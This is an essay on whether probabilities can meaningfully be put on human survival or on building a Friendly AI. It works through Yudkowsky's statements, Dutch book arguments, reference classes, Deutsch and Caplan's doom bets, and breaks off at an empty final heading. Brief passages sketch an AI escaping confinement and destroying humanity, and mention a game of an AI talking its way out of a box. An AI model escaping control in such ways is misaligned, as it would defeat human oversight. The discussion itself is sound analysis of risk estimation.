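# Can a Probability Be Put on Human Survival or on Building a Friendly AI?

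## The question as it was asked in 2008, and what a probability can mean

People who study the long-term future often give probabilities for events without precedent, such as human extinction or the construction of a machine far more intelligent than any person. Nobody can check these figures against past cases the way a weather forecaster can check a chance of rain against thousands of earlier days. Philosophers, forecasters and engineers disagree about whether the figures mean anything without such a check.

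Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then called the Singularity Institute), famously declined to give such a figure. On 8 October 2008 he published *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, an essay about working on problems that seem to have no solution. Near the end he reports that people ask him how likely it is that humankind will survive, that anyone can build a Friendly AI, and that he can build one himself. (Friendly AI is his term for an AI that is far more capable than people and whose goals are, and stay, good for them.) He replied "I really don't know how to answer" and added that he was not being evasive.

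### Four claims in one paragraph

Yudkowsky's explanation takes up a single paragraph, and it contains four separate claims.

He asks himself whether the chance must be zero because the task is impossible, and answers "Obviously not." This rules out only zero, so the chance could still be one in three or one in a billion.

This rests on a distinction Yudkowsky had drawn two days earlier, in *On Doing the Impossible*, between two uses of the word "impossible". Sometimes people mean that they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms. For example, anyone who understands gears can prove that no arrangement of them will make a perpetual motion machine. More often people mean "I can't see any way to do that", and Yudkowsky says he had always used the word in this sense. Someone who looks for a way and finds none learns more about their own understanding of the problem than about the problem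 itself. Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI was not impossible in the strict sense, but he could not guess whether it was beyond human beings, or beyond him in particular.

The next difficulty was that Yudkowsky was forecasting a project he was also running. The only intuition he could find was that the chance depended heavily on what he decided to do. A meteorologist doesn't have this problem, because her plans don't affect whether it rains.

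The last claim is that the chance depends on unknown unknowns, possibilities that the person making the estimate has not thought of. These and his choices left him with "a wildly unstable probability estimate".

None of the four claims denies that the question has a probability. An unstable estimate is still an estimate, and calling a chance non-zero is already a claim about its probability. Yudkowsky goes further in one sentence, where he writes that a person in his position might even be justified in refusing to use probabilities. That is a different position from saying that his estimate would be unstable, and the essay contains both.

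Yudkowsky's earlier piece *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, from July 2008, helps to show which of them he held more firmly. He wrote that the laws of probability always govern good reasoning, whether or not the reasoner mentions any figures. But he thought that someone with only a gut feeling of uncertainty should probably not turn it into a number, because the brain's built-in ways of handling uncertainty may work better than a clumsy conversion. On this view, refusing to give a number is a matter of technique, because the reasoner has a state of belief that ought to obey the laws of probability, and writing it down as "7%" may distort it.

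A reader of the October essay objected in the comments that cases in which the direct estimate is so uncertain are the ones best suited to the outside view, which means estimating a case from how similar cases turned out, without using its particular details. This is a fair challenge, because if the details produce only an unstable estimate, one might as well ignore them and count past cases. But the outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies supply the estimate, and the reader did not name one. Yudkowsky partly names one when he mentions impossible problems that he had solved before. He then says that Friendly AI is harder than any of them and that he plans to work on it for longer, so those problems differ from Friendly AI in at least two ways, one lowering the estimate and the other raising it.

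### What Friendly AI meant, and why he called it impossible

The term "Friendly AI" was seven years old by 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to mean producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system at or above that level, including those far beyond human level. Yudkowsky also held that a solution must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a solution would fail in the long run, and that a cautious designer should assume nobody can restrain the AI by force.

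Yudkowsky wrote that if you ask twenty futurists which behaviour counts as friendly, you get twenty answers. He thought that some of this disagreement was only about facts. In his example, one party on a planet wants cars to drive on the left and another wants them on the right, but both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use it. He summarised the goal for human readers as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but admitted that this would not work as an instruction to a machine. Three years later he revised the goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he joked that the text should not go badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. An update in the same paragraph says that the insight came after two days.

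*Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, states that programmers will probably never be able to write humane values into a machine line by line, so they need a method that generates those values automatically. The entry defines an "open problem in Friendly AI" as one that programmers must solve to build a Friendly AI but could plausibly skip when building a superintelligence with arbitrary values. If there are many such problems, a dangerous superintelligence is easier to build than a Friendly one.

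He called the task impossible while working on it full time, partly because every technique he knew looked certain to fail. He also used the word to filter out the shortcuts people kept bringing him, such as a community of AIs in which no single member needs to be trustworthy. He took any proposal that called for only an ordinary effort as a sign that its author had not seen the problem.

He had also seen problems he once thought impossible come to seem less so. In 1998 he wrote a long plan for a self-improving AI. Brian Atkins, who later became the institute's first funder, asked him whether a team of reasonable size could carry it out, and Yudkowsky said no, it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start by writing new programming languages and releasing them as open source, a strategy he came to regard as entirely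 wrong. He had at first left Friendly AI off his list because he thought it was obviously impossible and also pointless. He then reclassified it as "merely extremely difficult", which increased his workload.

This history weakens the inference from "I see no way" to "there is no way", because Yudkowsky had drawn that inference before and later took it back. But what changed in his account was mostly his own sense of difficulty. No Friendly AI existed at the end of it, and he reports that the problem as a whole came to look harder even as its individual parts came to look easier. His account is also subject to a selection effect, since people who spend ten years on an impossible problem and get nowhere seldom write essays about how it stopped seeming impossible. The episode best supports his remark about how unstable such estimates are. His estimate of the effort needed fell from a Manhattan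 Project to a small software group within about two years, mostly because he had thought more about the problem.

### "Easily larger than 10%"

By 2011 Yudkowsky was willing to put a figure on a related question, the chance that badly made AI would wipe us out. The mathematician John Baez, who had interviewed him, published a post on 24 April of that year about whether a concerned person should work on the environment or on Friendly AI. In *What To Do*, a forum thread about that post, readers were still arguing over the objections of the novelist Greg Egan, who thought little of the whole enterprise. In an exchange with Egan among Baez's readers, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the odds were "easily larger than 10%", which he did not consider small. He added that if someone could make a good qualitative argument that the chance was under 1%, AI was probably the wrong place for extra effort,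 and he would drop the subject until people had dealt with more realistic dangers.

His two statements don't quite contradict each other. In 2008 he declined to give a point estimate for survival or for Friendly AI, and in 2011 he gave a lower bound on the probability of extinction from one particular cause. If badly made AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping us out, then humankind has less than a 90% chance of surviving over the same period, whatever that period is. The chance of survival could still be anything below 90%. The bound constrains the probability of building a Friendly AI even less, because humanity could also survive by never building a powerful AI at all.

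The remark also gave no time period. When Baez asked about timescales, Yudkowsky answered that he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up; he found it much harder to say when than to say whether. Readers on another forum immediately began discussing the remark. One listed four ways to take it, from "the odds are easily larger than 10%" down to "there is a compelling argument that they are at least 1%", and asked to see calculations for even the weakest. He also wanted a date, and asked whether Yudkowsky meant the next fifty years. Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had once spoken of dividing his planning about equally between scenarios in which the great change came before roughly 2040 and scenarios in which it came later. If the recollection is right, he did have a distribution over dates, but it was very broad and he would not narrow it without evidence.

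A third reader tried to supply the missing argument. If civilisation lasts long enough, someone will write a self-modifying program of human-level intelligence. The program will improve itself until nobody can predict it in detail, and it will escape from any confinement. It could then destroy humanity, and would do so if badly instructed. The reader gave each step a high probability and could not see how a rational person would get a total below 12%, assuming that civilisation lasts. The reader had only a feeling that the chance of our destroying ourselves in some other way first was less than eleven in twelve. That leaves at least a one in twelve chance that civilisation lasts, and multiplying this by 12% gives a minimum of 1%, the level at which Yudkowsky had promised to change the subject. The same judgements therefore give "at least 12%" or "at least 1%", depending on whether one assumes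 that civilisation lasts, a condition that is easy to drop in conversation.

### Frequency, tendency and credence

The word "probability" has at least three standard meanings, and not all of them fit the question people were arguing about in 2008.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a series that turn out a certain way. About 51 of every 100 newborns are boys, so the probability that a newborn is a boy is about 0.51. This statement describes the whole series of births, and one can check it by counting.

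A probability can also be a physical tendency, which philosophers call a propensity. A carbon-14 atom has a one-half chance of decaying within about 5,700 years. We measure this tendency by watching a great many atoms, but it is supposed to be a fact about each atom, true even if no other carbon-14 atom existed.

Finally, a probability can be a credence, a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *The reluctance to give probabilities* (Nelson, 2008) gives the example of a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler, where you have no sensible method for picking the winner. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa held that you should give the wrestler a 0.5 probability of winning, just as you would for heads on a fair coin. Most people are happy to say 0.5 about the coin, but for the fight they would rather give no number or give a "probability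 of probabilities". The 0.5 for the coin is supported by frequencies and the coin's symmetrical shape, while the 0.5 for the fight rests only on the absence of any reason to prefer one side. Yet a person who must bet on both is in much the same position each time.

Human survival is more like the fight. It has no usable frequency, because there is only one humanity and it has not died out yet. We can count other things, such as the lifespans of mammal species or civilisations, but to get a probability for humanity from them we have to judge that we are relevantly like them, and that judgement is a credence. The record for solving "impossible" problems is no better. Yudkowsky had won three of five rounds of a game in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, and he called this the least impossible thing he had done.

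Perhaps the world of 2008 had some physical tendency towards human survival. If its future was already settled in every detail, the tendency was 0 or 1 and nobody knew which. If it was not settled, the tendency was somewhere in between, and nobody can rerun the world to measure it. Either way, the tendency does not help a person who has to answer the question. Tendencies do not apply at all to one part of the Friendly AI question, which is whether a workable design exists. That is a fact about mathematics and engineering rather than a matter of chance, so one can be unsure of it only in the way one is unsure of an unproved theorem.

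So the question can only be about credence. Credences can still be criticized for being inconsistent with one another, ignoring evidence, or proving less accurate than someone else's over many cases.

### How to grade a credence, and how to spend it

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events she gave 10% should have happened. A single event cannot show this, so calibration is a property of a forecaster's record, and it matters how that record was compiled. A list of only her misses or only her hits does not measure calibration. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions, did not explain how its examples were chosen. Its writer later conceded that it should have, since readers could not otherwise tell how representative they were.

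A scoring rule grades individual forecasts once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say 90% for rain, and you lose 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that you gave to whatever happened; with natural logarithms that is about −0.11 for rain and −2.30 for a dry day. Both rules reward honesty. Suppose your real credence is q and you announce p. By your own lights the expected Brier penalty is

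(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. You cannot improve your expected score by sounding bolder or more modest than you are. The drawback for the present question is obvious. The score arrives only with the outcome, and if the outcome is extinction there is nobody left to work it out.

People usually want a credence so that they can calculate an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, applies this to human survival. With the numbers it uses, completely solving the survival problem would make us 20 percentage points more likely to get a future that is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The gain is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Halving the 20 points would halve the gain, so an unstable credence makes the expected value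 equally unstable.

### Which event?

A credence has to be a credence in something, and here the questions put to Yudkowsky were in worse shape than his answer.

The probability that "humankind survives" depends on the period in question. If the risk of extinction were a constant one in a thousand every year, an illustrative figure, the chance of surviving T years would be 0.999 to the power T. That is about 90% for a century, 37% for a thousand years and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand years. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore answer "probably" and "almost certainly not" because they have different periods in mind. Without a date, the question becomes whether humanity will last forever, which few of the people who asked it can have meant.

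The word "survives" is also ambiguous. If a few thousand people lived in bunkers forever, humanity would have avoided extinction but not existential catastrophe, which also includes any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The calculation in *Better Futures* depends on this distinction, because in it humanity survives but still misses nine-tenths of what was possible. "Humankind survives" has no probability until someone specifies a date and a definition of survival.

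Putting a probability on "someone builds a Friendly AI" requires a test of success, which is hard to write. Comparing the machine with its specification is not enough, because Yudkowsky wanted a truly perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers had got the definition wrong. A year of good behaviour is not enough either, because the goals have to stay good. A forecaster could instead put a probability on a substitute, such as that by 2100 an AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task has been running for ten years and a named panel judges that people are better off for it. But that is not quite the original question, and how much the two differ is also uncertain.

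People asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that anyone *can* build a Friendly AI. This is different from asking whether someone will build one by 2100, which we will know by then. Whether anyone can build one depends on what humans are able to do, and only success would settle it. A century of failures would lower our credence that it is possible, but not rule it out.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

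When people ask whether a number like "10%" is meaningful here, they may have any of three questions in mind.

To be coherent, a probability must attach to a definite event and fit with the speaker's other probabilities according to the laws of probability. Some of these constraints apply even though Yudkowsky refuses to give a number. The chance that he can build a Friendly AI cannot exceed the chance that anyone can, so a person who gave 5% to the first and 2% to the second would have made a mistake, however little anyone knows about AI.

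Is it informative? A coherent number may still carry no news. The 0.5 for the wrestler is perfectly coherent, and it would have been 0.5 for any two fighters about whom you knew equally little. An informative number would have come out differently had the evidence been different. Yudkowsky brought this very complaint in July 2008 against the authors of a conference paper on the risks of physics experiments. Whatever earlier physics papers had appeared, he wrote, they would have used the same argument and made up the same probabilities. (He put the chance that he was right about this at 75%.)

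Whether a probability is useful depends on the decision at hand, and may have little to do with its precision. Yudkowsky's "larger than 10%" is vague, has no date, and had little support. But he had also said that he would work on something else if the probability were 1%, so he only needed to know which side of 1% it was on to decide what to do. A commenter on the essay *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* describes a more modest use, in which probabilities help make our beliefs and values clear. If a number leads to a recommendation that we reject on reflection, the model behind it has left something out. Probabilities used this way must be coherent, but they don't have to be right.

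## Does every uncertain question have a probability?

Yudkowsky declined to state a probability for human survival, but he could still have one. Many philosophers and statisticians think everyone has a probability for every question, because people have to act even when they are unsure, and their choices show how likely they think things are. The standard argument for this view comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed it in the 1930s.

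### Odds that guarantee a loss

De Finetti measured belief by the price a person would put on a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If you would buy or sell the ticket equally willingly for $30, your degree of belief in the statement is 0.30.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that costs one side money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how a bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose prices break the rules of probability. The simplest case comes from a supplement to another entry in the encyclopedia. A person believes both a statement and its opposite to degree 0.51, so she pays 51 cents for a ticket on each that pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one ticket must win, so she spends $1.02 to receive $1.

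Few people make so plain a mistake, but it is easier to miss when the events overlap. Suppose Ana gives a 15% chance to a first human landing on Mars before 2040, a 30% chance to a first landing in the 2040s, and a 35% chance to a first landing before 2050. The first two figures add up to 45%, so the third should be 45% too. A bookmaker sells her $100 tickets on the first two events for $15 and $30, and buys a ticket on the third from her for $35. Ana is now $10 down, and she stays there:

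| First landing | Ana collects | Ana pays out | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| In the 2040s | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| 2050 or later, or never | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

Each of the three trades was fair at the prices she named. She loses because she priced the same thing in two ways, once as a whole and once in parts.

The bookmaker can exploit breaches of the other rules just as easily. Anyone who values a ticket with a $100 prize at more than $100 loses money by buying it, and anyone who values a ticket certain to pay $100 at only $90 will sell it for $90 and then have to pay out $100. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to a person whose prices obey the rules. This matters because avoiding a Dutch book would be no reason to obey the rules if people who obeyed them were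 open to one too.

None of this determines which number to choose. A person who gives human extinction this century a probability of 0.0001 avoids a sure loss to the bookmaker as long as she gives survival 0.9999, and so does a person who gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

Ana can also avoid her loss by refusing to bet, and a person who never meets a clever bookmaker would have no reason to worry about incoherent prices if their only fault were that they lose money. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of all three trades and hand Ana a sure $10, which he calls a "Czech Book". He also repaired the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with coherent prices will then take a free $10 too, so incoherent prices lead to extra losses but no extra gains. Most defenders now treat the sure loss as a symptom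 of Ana valuing one thing at both $45 and $35, which they think would be wrong even if no bookmaker existed.

I think de Finetti's first step has a more serious gap, because it assumes that you have a single price at which you would either buy or sell. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky considers a ticket on whether fully self-driving cars will be on sale by 2030. He certainly wouldn't buy it for $80 or sell it for $20, so he puts his credence somewhere between 20% and 80% and says that 50% would not be too crazy. But someone else might pay at most $20 for the ticket and refuse to sell it for less than $80. She would pay at most $20 for a ticket on either side, so she would never spend more than $40 on a pair that is certain to return $100. No bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money, so the theorem gives her no reason to move to 50%.

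The argument also fits badly with the mathematical part of the Friendly AI question. If an unproved theorem is true, anyone who sells a $100 ticket on it for less than $100 is certain to lose money, even though nobody knows this yet. Strict coherence would require everyone to be certain of every such truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a person with no idea whether the theorem holds seems more reasonable with a confidence of 0.5 than with a certainty that happens to be right.

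### Dice in place of bookmakers

Ticket prices depend on more than belief. A person who needs cash, or who dislikes gambling, will offer less for the same ticket. Comparing two gambles with the same prize avoids this problem. If you would rather win $10,000 when a certain event happens than when a die shows six, your credence in the event is above one in six, about 17%. If the die wins on a five or a six and you still prefer the event, your credence is above a third. With an urn of 100 numbered balls in place of the die, you can find your credence as a percentage by changing how many balls win until you no longer care which gamble you get.

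An event can be given a probability even if it has no past cases. Someone who says she has no idea whether people will reach Mars by 2050 would probably still rather bet on it than on drawing the one winning ball from 100. If 99 of the balls were winners, she would probably rather bet on the draw. These choices imply that she puts the probability of reaching Mars by 2050 somewhere between 1% and 99%.

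The method breaks down for extinction because the winner cannot collect. Let s be your credence that humanity survives to 2100, and suppose that all prizes are paid in 2101 to you or your heirs. A ticket on extinction is worth nothing, while a ticket on the die showing six has an s/6 chance of paying someone who can spend the money. Everyone will choose the die, whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. Betting on survival does not help. The survival ticket pays off with probability s and a ticket on "anything but a six" with probability 5s/6, so everyone chooses survival. The choices stay the same if a one-in-a-million lottery replaces the die. If you took these choices at face value, you would conclude that everyone gives extinction a probability of zero.

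The comparison works again if the prize is survival itself, because nobody has to collect a payout. Suppose you could cancel one of two threats, either extinction through AI this century or a machine that will roll a die once this century and kill everyone if it rolls a six. If you would cancel the AI threat, you think it has more than a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of happening. But the choice is imaginary, so you lose nothing by answering carelessly.

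### A bet that pays the pessimist first

People can bet money on the end of the world if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for consumer-price inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT. The world does not count as ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone with control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world.

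Someone who forgot about interest would take these terms to mean that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 at least 50% likely, since he expects to repay $200 only if the world survives. But money now is worth more than money later even to people who expect to live. Let p be the probability of doom, and let r be the yearly return, after inflation, that a person would want for waiting if she were sure to be around. She is indifferent between the two sides of the bet when

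100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p).

There is one equation and two unknowns. Different values of r give very different beliefs:

| Yearly return wanted for waiting | Probability of doom at which the bet is even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At 5.5% a year, money doubles in 13 years, so someone who gives doom no chance would find the terms fair. Caplan knew this and described the bet as primarily one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates were unlikely to reach that level, but that this was still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

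The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since no one would repay a mortgage if the world ended either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030, compared with $200 under the bet. He would owe nothing on either if the world ended, so the bank loan is the better deal whatever he believes about AI. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow more cheaply, and it makes sense for that person even if they don't expect the world to end. Other readers pointed out that the terms also had to cover the risk that Yudkowsky would default or that the parties would forget to settle.

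Yudkowsky bet for a different reason. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky proposed to exploit that streak by having him bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", although he admitted that survival to 2030 was the most he had thought to ask for.

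Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn: $250 now against $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. With less than four years to run, the pessimist is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more. That rate is harder to explain as an ordinary loan, so accepting it is better evidence of belief, but a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should still do that instead. Caplan thinks people who took doom seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be. But someone who thinks doom by 2030 is 20% likely would, by their own estimate, have an 80% chance of spending the 2030s in debt, so only people close to certain of an early end have reason to borrow that way.

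A much older bet is more informative. A commenter on the 2017 post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 adjusted for inflation if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Interest at 5% above inflation would turn $10 into only about $43 over thirty years, so if Yudkowsky took the bet for the money, he must have thought that outcome a few percent likely at most. But the stake was only $10, and the outcome could fail to happen because nobody ever builds such an AI.

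### Uncertainty without numbers

Two economists published the classic case against giving every uncertain question a probability, both in 1921. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records, as with fires in a city's warehouses. A merchant can insure against such risks. But when he decides whether to open a new line of business, he has too few similar cases to count how they turned out. Knight called this "uncertainty", and argued that profit exists because somebody has to bear it.

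John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, held that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that many of these relations have no number. He thought some could not even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he wrote, rain may be neither more likely, less likely, nor exactly as likely as no rain. In 1937 he listed the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as matters for which there is no basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

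Ramsey was not convinced that Keynes's logical relations existed. In a passage quoted in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, he wrote that he did not perceive them and suspected that others did not either, because people agreed so little about which relation held between any two statements. He replaced these relations with degrees of belief, which he measured by what people would do.

But Ramsey's change of subject doesn't solve Keynes's problem of the black clouds. If Keynes were offered either $100 if it rains or $100 if a coin lands heads, he might be unable to choose. If this were because he thought rain and heads equally likely, raising the coin's chance of heads to 51% would make him choose the coin. But he might well still be unable to choose at 51%, and at 55%. In that case his beliefs fix a range rather than a single number, like those of the person who buys at $20 and sells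 at $80. He would pick one if forced to, but that wouldn't show that he had a single probability for rain.

### Which past cases count?

Someone who wants to base a probability on more than her own uncertainty will look for past cases, so she needs a reference class, the group of cases to count. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis was to reach sixty-one. The man belonged to two classes, and the records for fifty-year-old Englishmen gave a different answer from the records for people with tuberculosis.

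The spread is far wider for human extinction. If mammal species last a million years on average and die out at a constant rate, the chance that a species dies out in a century is about 1 in 10,000. If civilisations last 400 years on average, the same reasoning gives a civilisation a 22% chance of ending within a century. (Both lifespans are round figures for illustration.) Humanity is a mammal species and, at present, something like a single worldwide civilisation, yet the two estimates differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Neither comparison fits exactly, since a civilisation can end without its people going extinct, and no earlier mammal species built nuclear weapons.

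Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main interpretations of probability also have this problem, though people usually treat it as one for those who define probability as frequency. These include interpretations on which probability is a physical tendency or a degree of belief. If you treat probability as a degree of belief and say that any coherent credence is as good as any other, you don't need a reference class, but you have given no reason why anyone should be guided by your credence. If you say that credences ought to respect the evidence, you have to say which frequencies count as relevant evidence, which is the same problem as in Venn's example of the Englishman. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so "the probability given that he is English" and "the probability given that he is consumptive"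 can both be correct. He concedes that this does not tell anyone which of them to act on.

I think Hájek's argument helps both sides. A critic can't single out the probability of extinction for lacking a unique reference class, since the chance that your own house burns down this year doesn't have one either. But an insurer who picks a poor class for houses will find out by comparing predictions with what happens to thousands of houses, whereas extinction gives us only an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues formally that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

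### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper had a more ambitious reason for doubting such forecasts. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. If you could say today what someone will discover in 2050, you would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

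The physicist David Deutsch extended this from predictions to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His example was the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 claim that our present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. Deutsch contrasted this with Russian roulette, where nobody can predict how a round will end but we know the possible outcomes and the chance of each. The fate of civilisation depends on what people will think of and decide to do, he argued, so we don't even know the possible outcomes. Where new knowledge will matter significantly, he says, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" (quoted on the website Noah's Notes). He calls claims to know either "prophecy", and keeps the word "prediction" for what follows from good explanations. He also rejects Bayesianism as a whole. Joe Walker, who interviewed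 Deutsch in *Against Bayesianism*, describes it there as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs by probabilities.

Deutsch is right that we can't list the discoveries of 2050, but I think we can still say something about their effects. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves, but she can be very confident about who will win. Someone at a patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without describing any of them. Deutsch's rule would also stop us from saying that a cure for every cancer is unlikely to arrive by next Tuesday, because its arrival depends on new knowledge.

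These replies all rely on records of past events. We know that champions beat beginners because they have done it many times, and we know roughly how many patents came out last year. We have no such record of civilisations like ours facing threats like this one. Deutsch's argument is therefore weak as a proof that Rees's number is meaningless, but much better as a reason to doubt that Rees had much evidence for it.

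According to a forum post about his views, *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, Deutsch also thinks that serious attempts to get unknowable answers out of existing knowledge will be biased towards bad outcomes. This is presumably because we can already see many of our problems, while the solutions do not exist yet. But new knowledge produces dangers as well as remedies. The physicists of 1900 couldn't foresee nuclear weapons, for example. Deutsch would need a further argument to show that the remedies will outweigh the dangers.

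### Must a belief have a number?

Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher who follows Popper, attacks the step that all the arguments in favour share. Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, starts from a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that any measure of belief must behave like probability if three conditions hold:

1. A belief is a real number.
2. Your belief in "not P" depends only on your belief in P.
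3. Your belief in "P and Q" depends only on your belief in Q and your belief in P given Q.

Masrani rejects the first condition, which implies that for any two statements, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. He sees no reason to accept this. The "laws" of rational belief, he writes, vanish as soon as you stop making the assumption, whereas a law of nature such as the speed-of-light limit holds whether or not you accept it. He doesn't object to probability as a tool, and uses it when he plays poker.

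Masrani wrongly says that Dutch book arguments rest on Cox's theorem. Ramsey and de Finetti wrote before Cox and did not need his theorem. But Masrani's objection to Cox's premise also applies to Dutch book arguments, because de Finetti's use of a single price makes the same assumption in terms of money.

His argument from paradox is weaker. He lists more than a dozen paradoxes that he attributes to this way of thinking, and concludes that its defenders are asking the wrong question. But several of them have little to do with whether beliefs have probabilities. The St Petersburg paradox comes from multiplying small chances by unlimited prizes, and the mere addition paradox is about how to value populations. A person could assign a probability to every uncertain question and still avoid these paradoxes by changing her view about value.

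In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he proposes replacing credences with a procedure in which people suggest ideas, invite criticism of them, repeat this as often as the importance of the decision warrants, and choose whichever idea survives best. He denies that this lets people endorse whatever they like. If you tell your family that you plan to take up drinking and driving, he says, they will criticise the plan, and their criticism won't be arbitrary. That is surely true, but their main criticism will be that you are likely to crash. Debate is a good way to produce options and find errors, but people still need to say how likely a crash is, and two plans that both survive criticism may differ only in that likelihood.

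### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives the best-known recent answer to such objections in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first points out that everyone agrees an engineer may call a human landing on Mars by 2050 "unlikely". A landing on Pluto by then is also unlikely, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy is far less likely. People who want to tell these apart in words need more and more adverbs, and must agree on what each one means. Alexander argues that percentages make the same distinctions with less confusion.

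Alexander then argues that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. Like Raiffa with the boxer and the wrestler, he gives the same 50% to a fair coin and to an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled heads and tails. The 50% describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Similarly, he says, "no" is a fair answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested.

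Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who might say that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment. Their forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that the 17% still isn't a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He gives a shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

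Forecasters do well on questions about events like impeachments, which are rare, depend on human choices, and have no agreed reference class. This is a good answer to anyone who says that single events can't have useful probabilities, and it makes Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty look much less sharp than he claimed. But the 17% is credible because of a track record on hundreds of other questions that were answered within months or years. The 20% for AI has no such record behind it, and it's unclear whether forecasters who are excellent at predicting impeachments can also predict extinctions. Alexander accepts that people should hold numbers about AI more lightly, but he thinks giving a number is still the best way to express a tentative opinion.

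Alexander is less persuasive when he says that a person with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. That figure depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. If there are three (AI destroys the world, AI improves it, AI changes little), the same reasoning gives 33%. Keynes made this objection to equal division in 1921. Alexander doesn't need the claim, though, because, as he goes on to say, nobody is that ignorant. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

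I think the defenders can fairly say that a person can always give a credence, or at least a range, for a question clear enough to have an answer, and that her credences should be consistent with one another. They have not shown that she had one exact number in mind before anyone asked. Stating an estimate of extinction risk as a percentage also does not make it as reliable as an election forecast, which is usually what critics have in mind when they call such figures unfit for policy.

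### "Numbers should come from numbers"

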